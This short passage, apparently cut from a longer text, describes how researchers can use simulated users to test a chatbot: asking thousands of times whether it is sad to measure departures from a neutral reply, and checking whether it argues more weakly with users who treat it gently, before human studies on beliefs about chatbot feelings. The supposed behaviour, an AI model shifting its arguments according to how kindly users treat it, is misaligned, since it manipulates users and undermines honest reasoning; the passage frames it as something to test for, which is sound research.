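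Researchers can still use simulated users to test the chatbot and fix faults before recruiting people. Simulated users can ask it thousands of times whether it is sad, which lets researchers measure how often it departs from the neutral reply. Researchers can also check whether it makes weaker arguments to users who treat it gently. But they need human participants to measure how much a belief in the chatbot's feelings changes what people think and do.
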